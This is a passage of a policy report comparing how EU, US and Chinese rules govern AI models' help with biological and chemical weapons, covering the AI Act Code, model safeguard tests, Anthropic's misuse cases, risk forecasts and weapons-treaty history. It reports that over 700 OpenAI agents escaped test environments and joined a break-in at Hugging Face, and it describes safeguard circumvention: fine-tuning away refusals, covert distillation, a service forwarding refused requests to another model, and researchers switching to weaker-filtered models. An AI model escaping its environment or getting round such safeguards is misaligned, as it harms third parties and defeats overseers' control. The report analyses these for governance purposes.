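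Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral all signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to weapons, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

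Under the Code, developers must try as hard as a plausible attacker would to get dangerous help from the model, and their testers should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days an appropriate minimum for evaluating most risks. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. A developer that judges the risk unacceptable may not release the model.

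However, the developer decides what "unacceptable" means. It has to define measurable levels of risk and justify them to the AI Office, but the Code does not specify how much help with a pathogen is too much. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are levels of this kind, and another company could set its own higher. An open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, criticises the fact that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the Union to build the capacity to check those claims.

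The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious injury or damage. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, which in a biological attack could be weeks after the first infections. A developer that catches a user trying to make a toxin may not have to report it, because the reporting rules mention near misses only as supporting information about an actual incident. Elsewhere, the Code treats near misses as a reason for a developer to reassess its precautions.

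The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists grounds for a fine, including giving misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

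On 24 August, three weeks after receiving these powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

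These were cyber incidents, but an accident in biology would go through the same reporting system. The Commission's difficulty is discouraging because it had a binding law, a deadline and companies that did report, and no rival government obstructed it.

Virkkunen also told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside testers. This requirement is clearer in the Code than in the Act, since Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who should do it. Meta and Chinese companies that have not signed the Code could therefore argue that their own tests are enough.

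In July 2026 the European Union postponed some duties under its AI Act, which some people describe as a retreat from its AI rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and medical devices, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on schedule.

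### Federal guidance and state law in the United States

The short biosecurity section of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan mostly concerns synthesis screening, which the plan would make a condition of federal research funding. For AI models, the plan recommends that CAISI and the national security agencies build and update tests for security risks, and that CAISI evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. It also encourages open-weight models, partly so that American ones become the world's standard. The plan directs federal agencies but puts no duty on companies, so a developer can refuse to let CAISI test its model.

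The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 goes further in substance, because it calls for outside audits and names biosecurity and chemical threats. Like the European Code, it is voluntary, but a company that abandons the Code must still satisfy Article 55. The accord has no underlying federal duty, so a company that abandons it risks only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to companies that want federal contracts.

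Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets deadlines for agencies to improve their cybersecurity and aims to protect American technology from theft. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the British law firm Slaughter and May with American colleagues.

The binding American rules on weapons risks come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Help does not count if the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model, a test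 that resembles the idea of uplift.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators or to withhold a dangerous model. A company could lawfully release a model that helps with weapons if its framework allowed that and it described the risk honestly. That description would have to be public, so lawyers for future victims could read it.

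California's law addresses models that a company uses only internally more directly than the AI Act does. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. The AI Act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, although the Code also covers development. The difference could matter for weapons risks because a laboratory's strongest and least restricted model is often not available to the public.

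New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Slaughter and May's mid-2026 list of major state laws includes Illinois only for its rules on AI in hiring.

Federal action could also override state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding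 duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. A federal minimum would strengthen protections in the states with the weakest rules, while the original version might have weakened them in the states with the strictest. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under a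 Republican president.

### Chinese rules on weapons knowledge, services and biology

China's clearest statement on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It warns that models learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists and terrorists could use this knowledge to design and make such weapons. It also warns that open-weight releases can make it easier for criminals to build harmful models. The first version, from 2024, had already told developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. But the framework is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

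China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to text, images and other content that companies generate for the public there. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. A national standard sets out how to test the service, for example by checking that it refuses at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions. The standard mostly lists content risks, such as subversion, discrimination and false information, so a model could do well on it without anyone having measured whether it helps people grow a virus.

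These measures are stricter than the Western rules in one respect. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. An attempt to get help with a weapon would presumably qualify even if it failed, whereas the European and Californian duties generally apply only after harm has occurred. China's system depends on a degree of surveillance that many Europeans and Americans would reject, but its regulators may hear about some plots earlier.

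China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, restricts high-risk biotechnology research to approved organisations, and forbids individuals from buying the equipment and biological agents on a control list. Fines for banned biotechnology work start at 1 million yuan. The law applies to laboratory work and does not require anyone to test an AI model.

China has no single AI law comparable to the European one. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed detailed "red lines" that models should not cross, including for biological threats. These closely resemble the European Code's levels of risk but have no regulator to enforce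 them.

Beijing may have more control over companies than its published rules show. Officials can call in a company's managers and tell them to delay a release, and few Chinese companies would refuse. But foreign governments cannot see these instructions or count on them, and Beijing could change them without notice.

### One open-weight release in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to publish its parameters. In the company's tests, the model is much better than any earlier open-weight model at working out why an experiment with a known pathogen failed. It usually refuses such requests, but an engineer removes the refusals with a day of extra training.

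In the European Union, the company has to notify the Commission because the model is above the threshold. An open-source licence does not change this. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already made clear that the open-source exemption from some of the general duties does not cover models with systemic risk. If the company has signed the Code, it must also test whether its safeguards survive attacks such as the engineer's. These safeguards do not, so the company has to judge how risky the model is without its refusals. It could remove the relevant biology from the training data, offer the model only through its own servers, or conclude that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion to the AI Office.

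In the United States, no federal law applies. The company can ask CAISI to test the model and can ignore the result. California's law does not apply either, because 4 × 10²⁵ operations is less than half its threshold. If the company had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned enough to count as a large developer, it would have had to publish its assessment and follow its own framework, but it could still have released the model.

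In China, the rules that apply depend on how the company distributes the model. If it runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, it needs the security assessment, which may miss biological risks. If it only uploads the parameters to an international site, the Interim Measures probably do not apply, because they exclude developers that do not serve the public in China. The governance framework still advises caution, and officials might intervene.

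The company can therefore lawfully publish the model from the United States, and probably from China, without having to convince anyone that it is safe. European users can then download it. The AI Act covers models that foreign companies make available in the Union, so the Commission could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business, and withdrawing the model does not delete copies people have already saved.

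The release would also weaken rules for other companies. Under the Code, a developer does not have to protect a model from theft if someone has already published the parameters of a more capable one. The exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but it means a release in one country can lower the security that European rules require of other developers.

A biological design tool would probably escape these rules even more easily. The European threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and a tool that works only on DNA sequences may not count as one. Such tools also need far less computing than large language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the later European figure. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and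 none of the three powers has adopted anything similar since.

### Gaps, conflicts and what regulators could share

The argument that divergent rules block coordination combines two different problems: conflicts, where a company cannot obey one government without disobeying another, and gaps, where one government requires something that another does not. Conflicts make joint control difficult even for governments that want it. Gaps are dangerous too, but a government can close one by adding a rule, without others having to repeal theirs.

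Most of the differences over weapons arise where one set of rules lacks a requirement that another has. The European Code, California's law and the Chinese framework all describe the same basic danger, that a model could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. A developer can comply with both the European and Californian rules by meeting the stricter one on each point, and several American companies already do. The tenfold difference between the European and Californian computing thresholds affects which developers have to do the paperwork, but it would not stop the two governments from agreeing on a test for models above the higher threshold.

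A more practical obstacle is that governments may not recognize each other's tests. If each insists on its own, developers must repeat expensive work and may spend less time on each test. The Code lets developers rely on international standards where these address the same issues, and it requires outside evaluators to be qualified and independent without specifying which country they must come from. A CAISI test might therefore count in Europe if it met the Code's standards, though nothing obliges the AI Office to accept one. In a narrower arrangement, California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. No federal rule qualifies yet, but Brussels and Washington could use the same method.

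Confidentiality is a harder problem. Developers must give the AI Office random samples of their model's outputs from each relevant evaluation. In biology, these samples could include the instructions that the test was meant to keep from the public, and European law requires the Commission to protect them along with trade secrets. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests and lets officials share them with the federal government and state agencies, but its rules do not provide for sharing them with foreign regulators. European and Californian officials could therefore receive reports about the same accident and never compare them.

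Chinese law could conflict with European rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing counted the EU's AI Office as such a body, a Chinese developer could face a European fine for withholding documents and a Chinese penalty for supplying them. Beijing could avoid the problem by giving approval, so the obstacle is as much political as legal. Europeans could also still test an open-weight Chinese model, since they need no documents from China to do so.

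Regulators could start with the facts of an incident. Reports under the Code include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. Much of this reveals neither how to make a weapon nor how a model works, so American, European and Chinese officials could use the same short form while keeping their own thresholds and penalties. The form would have to cover more kinds of incident than Western rules do now, including thwarted attempts, which often reveal more about a safeguard than an attack that nobody can trace to a model.

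### The American complaint and the European reply

The sharpest dispute over legal differences is between two allies, the United States and the European Union. President Trump accuses the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Vice-President JD Vance argued in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

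The Commission replies that the Union has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory, and that its rules apply to every company that sells there, wherever it comes from. According to ECO, Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating the same incidents as the Commission.

On weapons risks, the European side has the stronger argument about discrimination. The threshold is based on the amount of computing, regardless of a company's nationality, and it applies to Mistral too. American companies bear most of the burden because they build most of the models above it. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents after both had disclosed such incidents. Meta's point about the Code is stronger, at least on outside testing, where the Code's requirement goes beyond the text of Article 55. A company can avoid that requirement by not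 signing the Code, but then it has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is adequate, without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept.

The dispute could still get in the way of cooperation. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The Commission confirms only that it has asked for information and is assessing the answers. Newsit notes that investigations could increase tensions with Washington, and they would come while Brussels is seeking American support for a global agreement on AI. A large fine might persuade the administration that European safety rules are a trade barrier, and make CAISI less willing to share test results with the AI Office. But if the Commission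 held back to avoid a quarrel, developers would learn that they can ignore the only binding rules of their kind that cover a continent-wide market.

The Commission could answer the charge of bias more convincingly by asking Chinese developers the same questions. DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same duties as OpenAI for any open-weight models that cross the threshold. Enforcing the rules strictly against American companies alone would support Trump's complaint and leave people an easier way to obtain a dangerous model.

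## Model tests, misuse reports and forecasts

A company may be able to publish a model in one country that another country's rules would have stopped. How much this weakens the stricter country's controls depends on how good the model is at weapons-related biology and chemistry, how readily it helps, and whether people refused elsewhere seek it out. Researchers have rough measurements of ability and helpfulness, but most of what they know about people's behavior after a refusal comes from the companies that refused them.

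### Few tests compare countries on biology

Most public comparisons of American and Chinese models leave out weapons-related biology. In 2025 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models on performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covered CAISI's usual subjects of cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

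UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. This is weak evidence about its safeguards in biology, because a model that attempts a cyberattack may still refuse to discuss a toxin.

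Chinese testers have looked at biology and chemistry more directly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers both. Its researchers acknowledge that the most direct method would be to measure how much a model helps people, but they used automated question sets to make a preliminary estimate of risk and decide when fuller tests are necessary. They could not rule out moderate risk for most of the models they tested.

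The consultancy Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that follows 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In May 2026 it reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The platform tracks cyber offence alongside biology and chemistry, so the overall misuse trend may hide differences between them. Even so, the reported improvement is some evidence against the prediction that a close race weakens safeguards.

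Some companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in the European Union. The grades cover safety in general, so they may not reflect the quality of a company's biology filters.

### The closest comparison of biology safeguards

CAISI came closest to a direct comparison in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, other Chinese models, and American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI graders judged how often each model fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave.

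GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The test measured willingness to answer and level of detail but not accuracy, so long, confident answers could count against a model even if they were wrong.

CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public uses them, with the filters their developers run alongside them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without such filters, as anyone could. It did not test Z.ai's online service, which might behave differently.

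This comparison is a fair guide to what an attacker could get, but it doesn't reliably show how careful the companies are. It also cannot separate the effect of a model's nationality from that of its openness, because every Chinese model in the safeguards test was open-weight and every American one was closed. Including an American open-weight model would have helped. If it had answered as freely as GLM-5.2, the result would suggest that open release was the problem and that rules aimed only at Chinese developers would miss part of it.

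The gap is probably larger in practice than in the test, because CAISI left every model's built-in refusals in place, and someone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can remove them. CAISI therefore describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the open-weight models.

### How much time a lead buys

A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after release, but it cannot recall an open-weight model or see how people use their copies. Open release also has benefits, including cheap access for scientists and independent scrutiny, and it allowed CAISI to examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

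Restricting only closed models delays access to their capabilities for roughly as long as open-weight developers need to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this lag was about four months. Other estimates differ, partly because they use different models and tests.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it evaluated in April, performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI also considers GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The other CAISI figure in the table is the time between those two releases.

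| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro | General ability | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Britain's AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

Suppose an American company released a model with a dangerous ability on 1 January and used filters to block access to that ability. A comparable open-weight model would appear around 1 May if the lag were four months, or around 1 September if it were eight. Either lag may be long enough to fix a software flaw that the model can exploit, but developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

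None of these figures measures a lag in weapons-related biology. Britain's AISI says that its cyber estimate can't be used to draw conclusions about other fields. Estimates of general ability need the same caution because they combine very different tasks.

CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, as if the models were students taking an exam. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

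The gap is much smaller on science questions. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. On a software test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 78% and 44%. A weapons maker would need both scientific knowledge and help with long practical work. Chinese open-weight models are close behind on the first but may be further behind on the second. Science tests on which every strong model scores near the maximum are also a poor guide to which model is better at hard problems.

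The lag may also shrink through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories of using it covertly on Claude. The company attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Distillation does not carry over Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic's own research suggests that it can pass on dangerous abilities, including in biology, even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject.

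Anthropic made this attribution itself, and it competes with these laboratories. If the technical finding is right, though, safeguards that make models refuse biology questions in one country would not keep the underlying ability from reaching models in another. An agreement on safeguards would then need to cover distilled models as well as the originals.

### Misuse that companies have reported

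The same Anthropic report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. These cases provide some evidence on whether people turn to more permissive models when one refuses.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function research* on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The application described civilian researchers, but a military institute was to host the work. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in places where the company does not offer it. The service's developer arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

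This is a clear example of shopping around, and an intermediary had automated it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other affected laboratories and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. The researchers described the work as making the virus lose functions. Still, these scientists kept returning to Claude, so they were not looking only for a permissive model.

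In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's more capable models blocked such high-risk work, so the researcher used two of the company's least capable models, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic judges that these models mainly helped with planning and clerical data analysis.

The filters let more through in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to understand how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause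 a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

None of these cases shows that anyone wanted a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in an interview for The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Some of the behaviour was suspicious, such as one toxin researcher's instruction to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. But scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors, and people in countries without access to Claude have an ordinary reason to hide their location. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, which apply whatever the user is working on.

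Press accounts could make the evidence seem stronger than it is. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* attributes to Anthropic the claim that the cases provide evidence of the models' capability. Anthropic had written this about its laboratory-style evaluations rather than the cases, in a passage explaining that such evaluations cannot show whether anyone would use a model to develop a weapon.

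The five cases are also selected examples. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, but it does not conclude that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The cases therefore provide little evidence about lone attackers.

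The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported one incident in which the user's aim was plainer. According to NTI, the user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Openly stating a wish to do harm does not necessarily make a user more dangerous, and Anthropic considers it often a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

Companies can report cases like these only because the requests pass through their servers. Nobody can produce an equivalent report for someone running an open-weight model at home, so a lack of known cases involving such models would not be reassuring. Developers of closed models could still share warnings, as Anthropic did, about services that forward refused requests to another company's model. These warnings have to reach the company whose model receives the requests, wherever it is based.

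### Forecasts of an epidemic

Neither refusals nor misuse reports show how much the danger has grown. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

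| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| As in the row above, with model safeguards and synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The tournament forecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI abilities. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards and screening remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. This is encouraging because neither measure depends on inspecting a rival's laboratories.

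But the scenario assumes a good deal of cooperation. Frontier models would have to be closed, developers would have to protect them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and major economies would have to require synthesis companies to check orders and customers. None of the three powers generally requires frontier models to be closed, and the American AI Action Plan encourages open-weight ones. The 0.4% estimate is for all these measures together and does not measure how much protection would remain if a large country stayed out.

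One of the hypothetical AI abilities already existed. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025. Most forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. The result does not establish that the annual risk is now 1.5%, because forecasters who thought it was years away may have pictured a system that was also far more capable in other ways.

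Forecasters have also overestimated what novices could do with AI. Before the laboratory trial described earlier, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to finish the core tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, but only 5.2% did. The forecast for novices with just the internet, 12%, was also too high. People seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much this would help beginners in the laboratory.

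A separate model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only lone attackers and combines historical cases, expert judgement and rates of comparable events. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and to design worrying attack plans, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

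These estimates are close to the institute's but do not independently confirm them, because both rely on expert judgement about an event with almost no precedents. Their agreement on direction is more useful than the exact figures. Even the lower estimates would justify cheap precautions, because the event, though unlikely in any given year, could kill a very large number of people.

### Interested testers and private questions

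Governments can usually find a reason to doubt foreign test results they dislike. CAISI is part of a government that wants American open-weight models to become the world standard. It announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and discussed censorship and national security alongside performance. Beijing could reasonably see the evaluation as partly a campaign against a competitor.

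CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss on those grounds. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and found that it resisted some attacks better than other Chinese models. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose the tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

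The biology safeguards test is harder to check. CAISI shows the response rates only in a chart and has published neither the questions nor their number. For the equivalent cyber test, it reports using 30 requests. CAISI has good reason to keep the biology questions private, since they could guide an attacker and let developers train their models to pass. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions were dangerous enough that a model should have refused to answer.

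Anthropic's report poses a similar problem. The company withheld the names of the countries, institutions and some of the agents involved, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, so another government cannot investigate or offer an innocent explanation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying Chinese competitors as unsafe. Its admissions that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped with some of the work are more persuasive because they are against its interest.

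Even tests done honestly may measure the wrong thing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objects to policies that rely on assessments without a sound theory or method, and calls for studies of the whole chain from information to materials, skills and laboratories. On this view, looking only at a model's answers can overstate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue instead that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in the difficulty of hands-on work create a false sense of security.

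Both criticisms apply to the comparison between countries. CAISI's biology test supports the claim that people can get sensitive answers more easily from Chinese open-weight models than from closed American ones. But showing how many more people could make a weapon would require something like the novice trial, run with models from both countries.

Testers also have unequal access. An American institute can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission, but a Chinese institute would need Anthropic's agreement to test Claude's biology filters, because the company does not offer Claude in China. If the US government wants Chinese officials to take its findings seriously, it could encourage American companies to let Chinese institutes run supervised tests, much as American and British institutes already test models together.

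Agreeing on how to report results would be easier than agreeing on the test questions. Each institute could publish the number of questions, their writers' qualifications, the grading method, the margin of error and which filters were on. None of this would help someone make a weapon, and Chinese and American officials could judge each other's results without handing over their private tests.

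## The record of the biological and chemical weapons treaties

Rival governments have signed two treaties on the weapons that AI might make easier to build, despite distrusting each other's claims about weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons while allowing peaceful biology and chemistry. The United States, China, Russia and every EU member state belong to both. Only the CWC has inspectors. Many of the same governments that accepted inspections for chemistry failed to agree on them for biology less than ten years later.

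### A ban without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, disarmament negotiators dealt with biological and chemical weapons together and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972. China joined in 1984.

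A demand for inspections would probably have ended the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it lost little by accepting a promise it could not check. Under the BWC, a government that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may hold a veto. In 2022, Russia took allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine to the Council and proposed an inquiry, but only China voted with Russia and the proposal failed.

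The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, which made it easy to sign but also easy to break. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

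Biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who has covered BWC meetings for two decades, gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The treaty's exact share cannot be measured, because armies also had reason to avoid weapons that are slow and hard to control.

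### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some would strengthen the treaty. Nobody has examined the science as thoroughly since, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

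Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some of their production plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that rewording could not fix it. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, that they would expose biodefence work and trade secrets, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. The first two arguments reflect the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

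The United States had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had built a small germ plant from commercial equipment and copied a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government had not included this work in its yearly BWC reports. The government called the work defensive, but an inspector who found the same things in Russia or China would have been alarmed.

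Governments were still far apart on many fundamental issues when the United States rejected the protocol, according to Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current BWC talks and was in Geneva at the time. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus and had to stop. A protocol without the United States would also have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

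Rivalry contributed little to the protocol's failure in 2001, though it can make joint control harder. Relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing were much better then than they are now, and the European Union, which supported the protocol, was on friendly terms with all three.

### Why chemical inspections were acceptable

The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how common they are in industry.

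| | Examples | Main rules |
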